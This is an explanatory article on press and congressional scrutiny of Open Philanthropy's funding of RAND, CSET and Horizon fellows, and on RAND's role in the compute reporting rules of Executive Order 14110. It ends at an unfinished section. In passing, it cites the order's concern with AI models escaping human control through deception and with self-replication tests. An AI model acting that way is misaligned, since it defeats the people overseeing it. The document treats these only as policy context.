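# Congressional and press scrutiny of Open Philanthropy's influence on US compute and AI security policy

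## The foundation, its grantees and the events of 2023 and 2024

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking foundation and a leading private funder of work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 and 2024, journalists, ethics watchdogs and members of Congress asked whether the foundation had gained improper influence over US policy on AI security and on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. They pointed to the salaries it financed in Senate offices and federal agencies, and to its gifts to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that helped the White House draft the October 2023 executive order on AI. The foundation was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit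 shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

The controversy reached a wide public on 13 October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. According to the article, Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Within days, Fortune (2023) repeated the story and described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is a strong word, since several of Politico's details came from a public website that listed the fellows and their employers. The listing does not settle whether the arrangement was open enough, and critics had more to say about that.

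### The foundation and its view of AI

By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The movement grew up in Silicon Valley and Oxford in the 2010s, and Matsakis writes that its followers first worked on problems such as global poverty, animal welfare and infectious disease, and only later turned to humanity's long-term future and to AI. Their reasoning is roughly that an event that killed billions of people would be worse than almost any other harm, so even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal of money. By 2023 the effective altruist label had become a liability in Washington, after one of the movement's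 biggest backers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was arrested on fraud charges the year before.

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on that sort of scale. For AI, it covers deliberate misuse, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and accidents in which people lose control of the system. Open Philanthropy set out its own version in 2019 in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the page that explains its largest grant in this field. The foundation's staff worried there about accidents and about "emergent effects", dangers that appear only in a system as a whole, as when an arms race pushes each side towards striking first. They thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to these dangers, and that better advice could correct this.

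The same page lists the staff's reservations. Surprisingly, given what came later, they feared that regulation of AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that their own grantee might bring it on too early. So the foundation did not enter Washington in 2019 with a regulatory programme, or at least not one it was willing to put in writing.

Open Philanthropy's critics in 2023 mostly objected to its priorities. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the concern with catastrophe was "speculative science fiction". He and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared it would distract lawmakers from the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that existing systems caused.

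### The organisations it paid, and the agency

RAND is a nonprofit that does policy research, mostly for government. Around 2020 it had 1,950 researchers and drew about 83 per cent of its $357 million in revenue from federal sources, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*. Its president, Jason Matheny, previously ran IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and held senior technology posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022.

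Between those two jobs Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on new technologies and their security implications. Open Philanthropy paid for its launch in early 2019 and remained its main funder. When CSET announced its enlarged grant in 2021, it reported that it had more than 50 full-time staff and that former employees worked at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress.

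According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023), the Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical expertise and helps them find policy placements of one or two years. Its first cohort, in 2022, carried Open Philanthropy's name, and the foundation listed 15 fellows with their hosts: two in Senate offices, three in federal departments and agencies, and ten at think tanks and other nonprofits. Horizon's founders worked as consultants to the foundation until they had their own legal entity. Matheny also had a link to Horizon, though accounts of it differ. Senator Ted Cruz described Matheny as a member of Horizon's board in a September 2024 letter, while the Washington Examiner later reported that he was on its advisory board "at one point".

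The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In late 2023, following the executive order, it set up the AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) to write technical guidance on the risks of AI and to fund research by outside organisations. The December 2023 press article *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that RAND was one of the intended recipients of this funding, citing two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company. NIST had not publicly named any recipient.

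### The grants

Most of the sums are public because Open Philanthropy published its grants and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists the same awards with dates. The first AI grant to RAND, in April 2023, went to a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records a smaller grant for the same programme and fund a year later.

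In October 2023 the list of purposes grew to four, as Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* added RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists the same four. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* shows that the August 2024 gift went to that centre alone. Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist who had pressed Congress to act on AI risk, led the centre. The source for the most recent gift, made in September 2025, is a third-party database entry, Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026).

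Horizon's later income is harder to trace. The tax filings behind Granted AI's *Horizon Institute For Public Service* show $11.8 million from Good Ventures for general support in 2023, compared with the $13.1 million that the same site gives as Horizon's annual revenue. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $10.9 million from National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, and the filings don't identify the original donors, so it is unclear whether any of that money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

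| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch of the centre, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million ($42 million by CSET's account) | General support, over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2022 | First fellowship cohort (later Horizon) | $2.9 million | Fellows, some of their hosts, running costs | Open Philanthropy |
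| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million | General support | Granted AI |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million (Politico) or $14 million (funder) | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training; research fund; graduate school; China centre | Open Philanthropy |
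| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training; research fund | Good Ventures |
| July 2024 (inferred) | RAND | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Same four purposes as October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | RAND | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing | Longterm Wiki |

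The July 2024 date is an inference, because the page for the August gift mentions support in July and only the $5 million gift fits that description.

Every gift Open Philanthropy made to RAND from April 2023 to May 2025 was "to be spent at the discretion of" RAND's president. Matheny decided which programmes would get the money, and the foundation then published his allocation. By contrast, an earlier and far smaller grant to RAND, of $30,751, was for exploratory work by one named researcher, Andrew Lohn, on methods of AI assurance.

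A discretionary gift gives the donor less formal control over the research than a grant like Lohn's, but it also makes the money depend on the donor's confidence in one man. The foundation's staff expressed that confidence openly, writing that they had "been impressed with Matheny's past work". In 2019 they wrote that he broadly shared their interest in cost-effective ways of doing good, and added that they would have to reconsider their support for CSET if he left. A funder who chooses a recipient for those reasons may have little need to direct the work. None of this shows whether Matheny and the foundation's staff discussed how the money would be used before he decided.

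Two published totals for Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND differ because they count different gifts. Politico reported in October 2023 that RAND had received "more than $15 million" that year for AI and biosecurity, which matches the sum of $5.5 million in April and $10 million in May. In a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million the year before for work on the risks of advanced AI. His footnote cites the grant pages for April and October 2023, and those two gifts total exactly $16 million. He left out the May gift because it was for biosecurity, while Politico left out the October gift, which the foundation may not yet have made or published when the article appeared.

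Neither figure is RAND's full total for 2023. The three gifts that year come to $26 million using Politico's figure of $10 million for the biosecurity gift, or $30 million using Open Philanthropy's own figure of $14 million. A later top-up would explain the difference. Gifts in 2024 and 2025 bring the sum to $52 million or $56 million. The 2023 gifts were modest relative to RAND's annual revenue around 2020, at about 7 or 8 per cent, but very large relative to its income from all foundations at that time, which was between $21 million and $32 million a year (the published dollar figure and the published percentage do not agree).

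The $97 million figure for CSET that the Washington Examiner and others use needs a similar correction. It combines grants of $55 million and $42 million but omits the January 2021 grant. Open Philanthropy's three grant pages add up to $101.9 million.

### Timeline, April 2023 to September 2024

The grant records list only the month, so they do not show whether the October 2023 gift came before or after the president signed the order.

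- April 2023: Open Philanthropy gives RAND $5.5 million.
- 19 April 2023: Alstott emails a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group.
- May 2023: Open Philanthropy gives RAND at least $10 million for biosecurity.
- 22 June 2023: Matheny presents *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as testimony to the House Science Committee.
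- September 2023: Matheny joins the trust that oversees the AI developer Anthropic.
- 19 September 2023: Alstott testifies on AI threats before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee.
- October 2023: Open Philanthropy gives RAND $10.5 million.
- 13 October 2023: Politico publishes its report on the Horizon fellows.
- Late October 2023: Matheny tells an internal meeting that RAND's analyses "informed" an executive action due the next week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.
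- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 2 November 2023: NIST personnel speak with staff of the House Science Committee.
- 14 December 2023: Six leaders of that committee, three from each party, write to NIST's director about AI safety research funding, as the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) records.
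- 15 December 2023: Politico reports on RAND's part in drafting the order.
- 23 February 2024: Politico reports that AI safety groups with billionaire backing are stepping up their lobbying.
- April 2024: Open Philanthropy gives RAND $2.5 million.
- July 2024: Open Philanthropy gives RAND a further $5 million.
- August 2024: Open Philanthropy gives $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.
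- 29 August 2024: NIST announces that the AI Safety Institute has signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 13 September 2024: Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, writes to Matheny and asks for documents on RAND's role in the order by 27 September.

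## The compute reporting rules and RAND's part in drafting them

In September 2024, Cruz wrote to RAND to ask about its part in Executive Order 14110, particularly section 4. The compute rules, in section 4.2, were narrower than some critics claimed.

### What the order required

Section 4.2 of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One fell on companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. Section 3(k) defines this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), is trained on broad data, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts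 make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards to the finished product.

A company in this position had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training of such models, including the physical and digital security around the training;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them (weights are the parameters after training, and anyone who copies them has the model);
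- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what the company did about the results.

The duty to report test results was weak at first. NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, a company had to disclose only the results of tests it had already conducted in certain areas, such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

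The other duty applied to any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a set of machines networked closely enough to train one model together. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

Section 4.2 imposed a reporting requirement, not a licensing one, so the Commerce Department could not use it to stop a training run or block a release. In the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". He correctly narrowed this to dual-use foundation models in the next sentence.

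Biden based both duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence. Section 4.2(c), which dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies, relied instead on the president's emergency economic powers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) added identity checks by foreign resellers of American cloud services.

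The Secretary was to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until then, interim thresholds applied:

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Machines in a single data centre, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second |

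### What the thresholds meant in practice

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token: two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training program works out how to correct it.

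Developers can reach 10^26 operations with many combinations of N and D. One widely used ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes D = 20N and the total 120 × N². At that ratio, a model reaches 10^26 with about 913 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A model with only 100 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, was one of the largest openly available models of that year, but it would have fallen outside the interim rule. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

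The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. By the same formula, a model with 5 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 3.3 trillion units of sequence data. The threshold fits awkwardly with the definition in section 3(k), because a model that small lacks the required tens of billions of parameters and its training data is specialised. The drafters evidently wanted to cover small models that might help someone design a pathogen, and they did so through the interim thresholds without changing the definition.

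A cluster at the capacity threshold would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to complete a training run at the compute threshold. Real clusters never sustain their theoretical peak in training, and at 40 per cent of peak the run would take 29 days.

This was a very large machine for 2023. Nvidia's H100, then the leading training chip, is rated at a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly used, so reaching the threshold would have taken about 100,000 of them. But the order did not specify a numerical precision, and the H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so an owner counting those would have reached the threshold with about 50,000. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could still have finished a training run of 10^26 operations in under ten months at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak. The developer would have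 had to report the resulting model, even though the cluster's owner had no duty to report the cluster.

### The evidence that RAND helped to write it

The firmest evidence comes from RAND itself. Before there was any public controversy about the order, Matheny told staff that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and the coming executive action, according to remarks quoted by the Washington Examiner. But a chief executive talking to his own staff has some reason to play up the organisation's influence, and informing an order is much less than drafting it. In his letter, Cruz turned an admission of this kind into the stronger claim that Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's help with the drafting.

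The claim that RAND helped draft the executive order comes from a Politico article of 15 December 2023. According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND personnel provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* cites the same article for the view that RAND researchers were key influences on the order's requirements. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) goes further and has RAND "drafting the final documents". The RAND statement it quotes does not support this, because the spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said only that RAND does research and shares it with policymakers. All three accounts depend on Politico, so they amount to one source, and none reproduces a draft.

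RAND described a more modest role. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson said that it had given initial recommendations for some provisions. In a 2025 statement to Fox News, quoted in *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, RAND said that its researchers "did provide technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" at policymakers' request. RAND also said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

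These accounts overlap, because a recommendation for a provision can easily take the form of proposed wording, which a reporter could fairly call a draft and a spokesperson could fairly call technical expertise. They differ on how much text RAND supplied and how much of it survived, which could be settled only by examining the drafts. It also matters who approached whom. RAND says the government asked for help, which is plausible. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had recently left the Defense Department, described a "dramatic shortage of AI talent" in government, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Alstott had worked in the White House science office and at the National Security Council before he joined RAND, so he would have been an obvious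 person to call, as a former colleague with the right expertise.

The statement that Matheny had "no role" needs qualification. He had left the White House about 16 months before Biden signed the order, so he did not write it as an official, and he may well have left the later work to Alstott's team. But he had publicly proposed the core of section 4.2 to Congress four months before it appeared.

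### Alstott's six recommendations beside the text

Cruz wrote in his letter that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had given Congress the year before. In a footnote, he invites readers to compare Alstott's testimony with the order, but he does not match the items one by one. Alstott gave that testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed the order.

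| Alstott's recommendation | Nearest provision in the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Require that large clusters be reported and secured, with identity checks on anyone who runs a very large computation | 4.2(a)(ii): owners report clusters. 4.2(c) and (d): proposed reports and checks for foreign cloud customers only. No security standard for clusters | Partial (reporting matches) |
| 2. Require developers of powerful models, perhaps those above 10^26 operations, to guard against theft and leaks | 4.2(a)(i): developers describe their security measures, with no minimum standard | Partial |
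| 3. Have independent assessors examine frontier models before, during and after training, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | 4.2(a)(i)(C): developers report red-team results. No independent assessor and no power to hold a model back | None on the main point |
| 4. Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Nothing comparable in section 4 | None |
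| 5. Require sellers of gene synthesis services and machines to know their customers | 4.4(b): a federal framework encourages screening, including of customers, and becomes a condition of federal research funding | Partial |
| 6. Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | 4.4(b): the same framework covers methods for screening sequences, but sets no length | Partial |

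On this reading, four recommendations have a partial match and two have none. Only the reporting of large clusters went into the order more or less as Alstott had proposed it. A reader more generous to Cruz could count the red-team reports as a weak match for the third recommendation, which would make five. The fourth, a safe harbour, is harder to match. Section 4.2 made companies tell the government about their models, whereas a safe harbour gives them legal protection so that they will share problems with each other and with agencies. The closest provision elsewhere in the order is a programme for recording clinical errors caused by AI.

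So the claim is false as Cruz put it, but a weaker version is true. Section 4 covered most of the subjects on Alstott's list, including the unusual pairing of AI compute with gene synthesis, and it used his figure of 10^26.

The order was also consistently weaker than Alstott's proposals. Alstott wanted developers to meet a security standard, while Biden asked them to describe what they were doing. Alstott compared his independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and he told the subcommittee that the government could give a model "a green light or a red light". The order contained no such power. If RAND's drafts resembled its testimony, somebody in the government removed the strongest parts before Biden signed. RAND may also never have included them, perhaps because an executive order cannot create a licensing system without a statute behind it.

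### Matheny's testimony and the older sources

Matheny's June 2023 testimony to the House Science Committee is the closest public forerunner of section 4.2. He proposed that companies report the development or distribution of large AI clusters, training runs and trained models, and suggested thresholds of 1,000 chips, 10^26 operations and 100 billion parameters. The order also required reports on large clusters and training runs, and it used the figure 10^26. Instead of a reporting threshold of 100 billion parameters, it included "at least tens of billions" of parameters in its definition of a dual-use foundation model.

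The cluster threshold changed most. The chip counts below assume H100s, which neither witness specified. The times are how long a run of 10^26 operations would take at the chips' theoretical peak speed.

| Proposal | Cluster threshold | Approximate H100s | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, June 2023 | More than 1,000 AI chips | 1,000 | 3.2 years |
| Alstott, September 2023 | More than 10,000 advanced AI chips | 10,000 | 116 days |
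| Order, October 2023 | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | 11.6 days |

Each version exempted more clusters than the one before. Matheny's figure would have covered clusters at many universities and medium-sized companies that had no realistic prospect of training a frontier model. The order's threshold was above the capacity of any cluster publicly known at the time. These changes are evidence that the White House did not simply copy RAND's numbers, though RAND could have revised them in private. Someone who knew the hardware well wrote the order's technical definition of a cluster, which specifies a network speed and requires the machines to be in one data centre. Neither testimony contains that definition.

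Some of Matheny's other suggestions went further than anything in section 4. He asked for research on controls built into AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without safeguards. He also wanted federal contracts to require cloud providers to identify every customer before the customer trained a large model, while section 4.2(c) covered only foreigners.

*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny's March 2023 testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, contains an even earlier version of the idea. He recommended that officials "consider requirements for tracking" where high-performance computing hardware went and what its owners used it for, but he gave no thresholds. That September, Senator Mitt Romney opened Alstott's hearing by remarking that "some have suggested" controlling AI through the location and movement of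 powerful chips. Romney did not name the people he had in mind, and he sat on the committee that had heard Matheny in March, so his remark does not show that the idea had independent support.

The witness lists raise a similar difficulty. Two of the three witnesses at the September hearing came from organisations that Open Philanthropy funded: Alstott from RAND and Dewey Murdick from CSET. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's record of the June hearing, lists both Murdick and Matheny. Alstott and Murdick did not fully agree, however. Alstott warned in September that existing AI could already assist with biological attacks. Murdick replied in effect that the information barrier was "already extremely low" and that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. He also asked for both voluntary and mandatory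 reporting of AI incidents, which section 4.2 did not include.

Other parts of the section can be traced more clearly to sources outside RAND. The rules for foreign cloud customers build explicitly on Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. That order called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, and Biden extended the scheme to the training of large AI models. Gene synthesis screening goes back further. The Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance for the industry in 2010, and section 4.4(b) directed officials to incorporate existing government guidance where appropriate. In July 2023, seven AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised the White House that they would protect unreleased weights and have their models tested before release. An official who wanted to turn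 those promises into reporting duties would have written something like section 4.2(a)(i) without RAND's help.

RAND therefore has the strongest claim to authorship of the compute thresholds and the reporting of domestic clusters. Even there, the resemblance doesn't prove that anyone used a private draft, because Matheny and Alstott had published their proposals and White House staff could have read them. The resemblance to published testimony is consistent with either heavy private involvement or none. The evidence that RAND helped with the drafting comes from Politico's reporting and RAND's admissions, and comparing the texts shows only that both are plausible.

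### The Defense Production Act and the end of the rules

Republican opponents of the order objected early to its legal basis, the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act during the Korean War so that the president could put defence orders first and expand the supply of scarce goods. The opponents argued that Biden had stretched this wartime supply law to oversee a new technology without a vote in Congress.

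The act lets the government collect information from industry, and the Commerce Department has long used this power to survey defence suppliers. A report on the location and capacity of the largest AI clusters looks much like such a survey. Red-team results are harder to justify under the act, because they concern whether a product is dangerous, while the act is mainly about whether the country can obtain enough of it. It was also harder to justify requiring the reports "on an ongoing basis", as the order did. The order links safety to supply with the phrase "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". A court might have accepted that link, but none ruled on the question while the order was in force.

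In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. The department also proposed its rule on foreign cloud customers that month. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent version of the reporting rules. Companies would have had to report every quarter on activities under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for training runs and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. It raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau published the proposal two days before Cruz sent his letter to RAND.

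The bureau never finalized the rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending Section 4.2's reporting requirements after less than 15 months. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also uses the 10^26 figure to define a frontier model.

### What Washington brought back in 2026

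Cybersecurity concerns brought the Trump administration's attention back to frontier models in 2026. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, officials began to consider federal evaluation of such systems before release. In May, Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before public release. The agency had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. The agreements went further than Biden's reporting rules in section 4.2, which had relied on companies to describe their own tests, but they were weaker in that participation was voluntary.

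Trump's order of 2 June 2026 kept that voluntary approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes a framework in which a developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if it does, may give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

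The method of deciding which models are covered is also quite different. The National Security Agency decides through a classified benchmarking process that measures advanced cyber capabilities, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order gives no public definition of a covered model, and that the same official sets the standard and applies it. Biden's threshold was crude, since compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a company could work out for itself whether it had crossed 10^26. A capability test comes closer to measuring the danger, but outsiders cannot check how the agency applies it.

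On 29 September, the White House announced a second initiative, a "super intelligence" executive order together with an industry accord. The vice president presented it as a choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). In early December, its participants set a 31 December deadline for hiring external safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and gives further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

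Outside auditors are closer to Alstott's third recommendation than anything in Biden's order. But neither the June framework nor the accord restores any of the central duties in section 4.2, which were to report planned training runs, the custody of model weights and the location of clusters.

The government may now be doing more than the "voluntary" label suggests. The Brennan Center says the Commerce Department has asserted broad authority over access to AI models, although the June order gave it only a consultative role in designing the tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further and describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. If this is right, an administration that revoked a reporting rule as excessive has moved close to licensing in practice, without the published criteria that a licensing law would need.

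Congress could pass such a law but had not by early December 2026. A House bill of June 2026 would have required frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Hashim and colleagues compare three later proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release. SAFE AI, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit the inputs to frontier development, which could include compute. Most of its measures would take effect only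 after 18 months. In 2023 Alstott requested that the government have the power to hold back a model, but Biden's order left it out. Any of the three bills would grant that power.

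## The case against foundation-paid staff in Congress and agencies

Open Philanthropy also paid for fellows who worked inside the government, whereas RAND advised it from outside. These fellows were the main subject of Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The ethics specialists Politico interviewed thought the arrangement was improper regardless of what the fellows believed. Two AI researchers objected more to the beliefs they expected the fellows to bring.

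### The fellows and their offices

Politico found more than a dozen fellows, a small number for Washington, but several worked for senators who were writing AI bills. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three chief lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently joined Josh Hawley in proposing to require a government licence for companies working on advanced AI.

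| Host in Congress | The fellow | Host's reply to Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Heinrich (Democrat) | Worked on AI | The senator decides policy, and senior aides always supervise the fellow |
| Sen. Rounds (Republican) | Worked on AI | None |
| Sen. Young (Republican) | Worked on biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement" in AI policy and mostly supports a biotechnology commission |
| Sen. Blumenthal (Democrat) | Worked on AI, came directly from OpenAI | The senator makes his own decisions; no answer on whether the fellow worked on licensing |
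| House Science Committee | Worked on AI | The fellow works under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Worked on AI, later joined the permanent staff | The fellow dealt largely with the CHIPS and Science Act |

Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET. The programme had evidently moved closer to legislation since its first year, 2022, when Open Philanthropy listed only two congressional placements among its 15 fellows, one with Heinrich and one with a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

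There is much less evidence of what the fellows did. On a web page, Open Philanthropy promised work that included "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress. Photographs show the Heinrich and Rounds fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Politico concluded that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles" in writing AI bills. That is a fair inference from the job description, but Politico did not trace any provision to a fellow.

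### How Horizon grew out of Open Philanthropy

Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, trained as a political scientist, worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch CSET. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that CSET had found it risky to hire technical people with no policy experience, and that he knew of few programmes where they could get that experience. Open Philanthropy agreed to house a trial fellowship, and after one cycle it gave Horizon grants to launch.

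Politico wrote that the foundation "effectively created" Horizon, while Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently from the beginning. Both accounts can be right, because the idea and the daily management seem to have been Zwetsloot's, and the foundation supplied the name, the legal home and the money.

Fellows begin with about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training on how policy work is done and who does it. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and junior fellows, mainly recent graduates, earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said he kept pay near government levels to avoid attracting people who would leave once the fellowship ended.

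### Who benefits from a fellow's work

Tim Stretton directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft legislation or brief lawmakers where the funder could conceivably gain. Open Philanthropy had a policy interest in AI, since it had published its view of the dangers and was spending heavily to reduce them. It is less clear whether it also stood to gain, which depends on how one regards its links to OpenAI and Anthropic.

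Stretton went too far when he described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy was a foundation, and Blumenthal's fellow had left OpenAI before arriving. The description better fits another programme, which AI companies helped pay for.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that the foundation took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consultants to the foundation. He called the suggestion of a financial motive "misguided". Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no policy goals and did not steer fellows to particular offices. He later told the Chronicle that Horizon turned away donors who wanted to influence specific policy outcomes.

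These replies address a charge of control, but Stretton's objection does not depend on control. A fellow whom nobody at Open Philanthropy had met could still spend a year on a bill that the foundation cared about. The host offices' replies have a similar weakness. Close supervision by senior aides makes it less likely that a fellow will insert something into a bill unnoticed, but Stretton wanted offices to keep fellows off such bills. Only Young's office and the Commerce Committee said anything to suggest that their fellow mostly worked on something else.

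### Whether the arrangement was hidden

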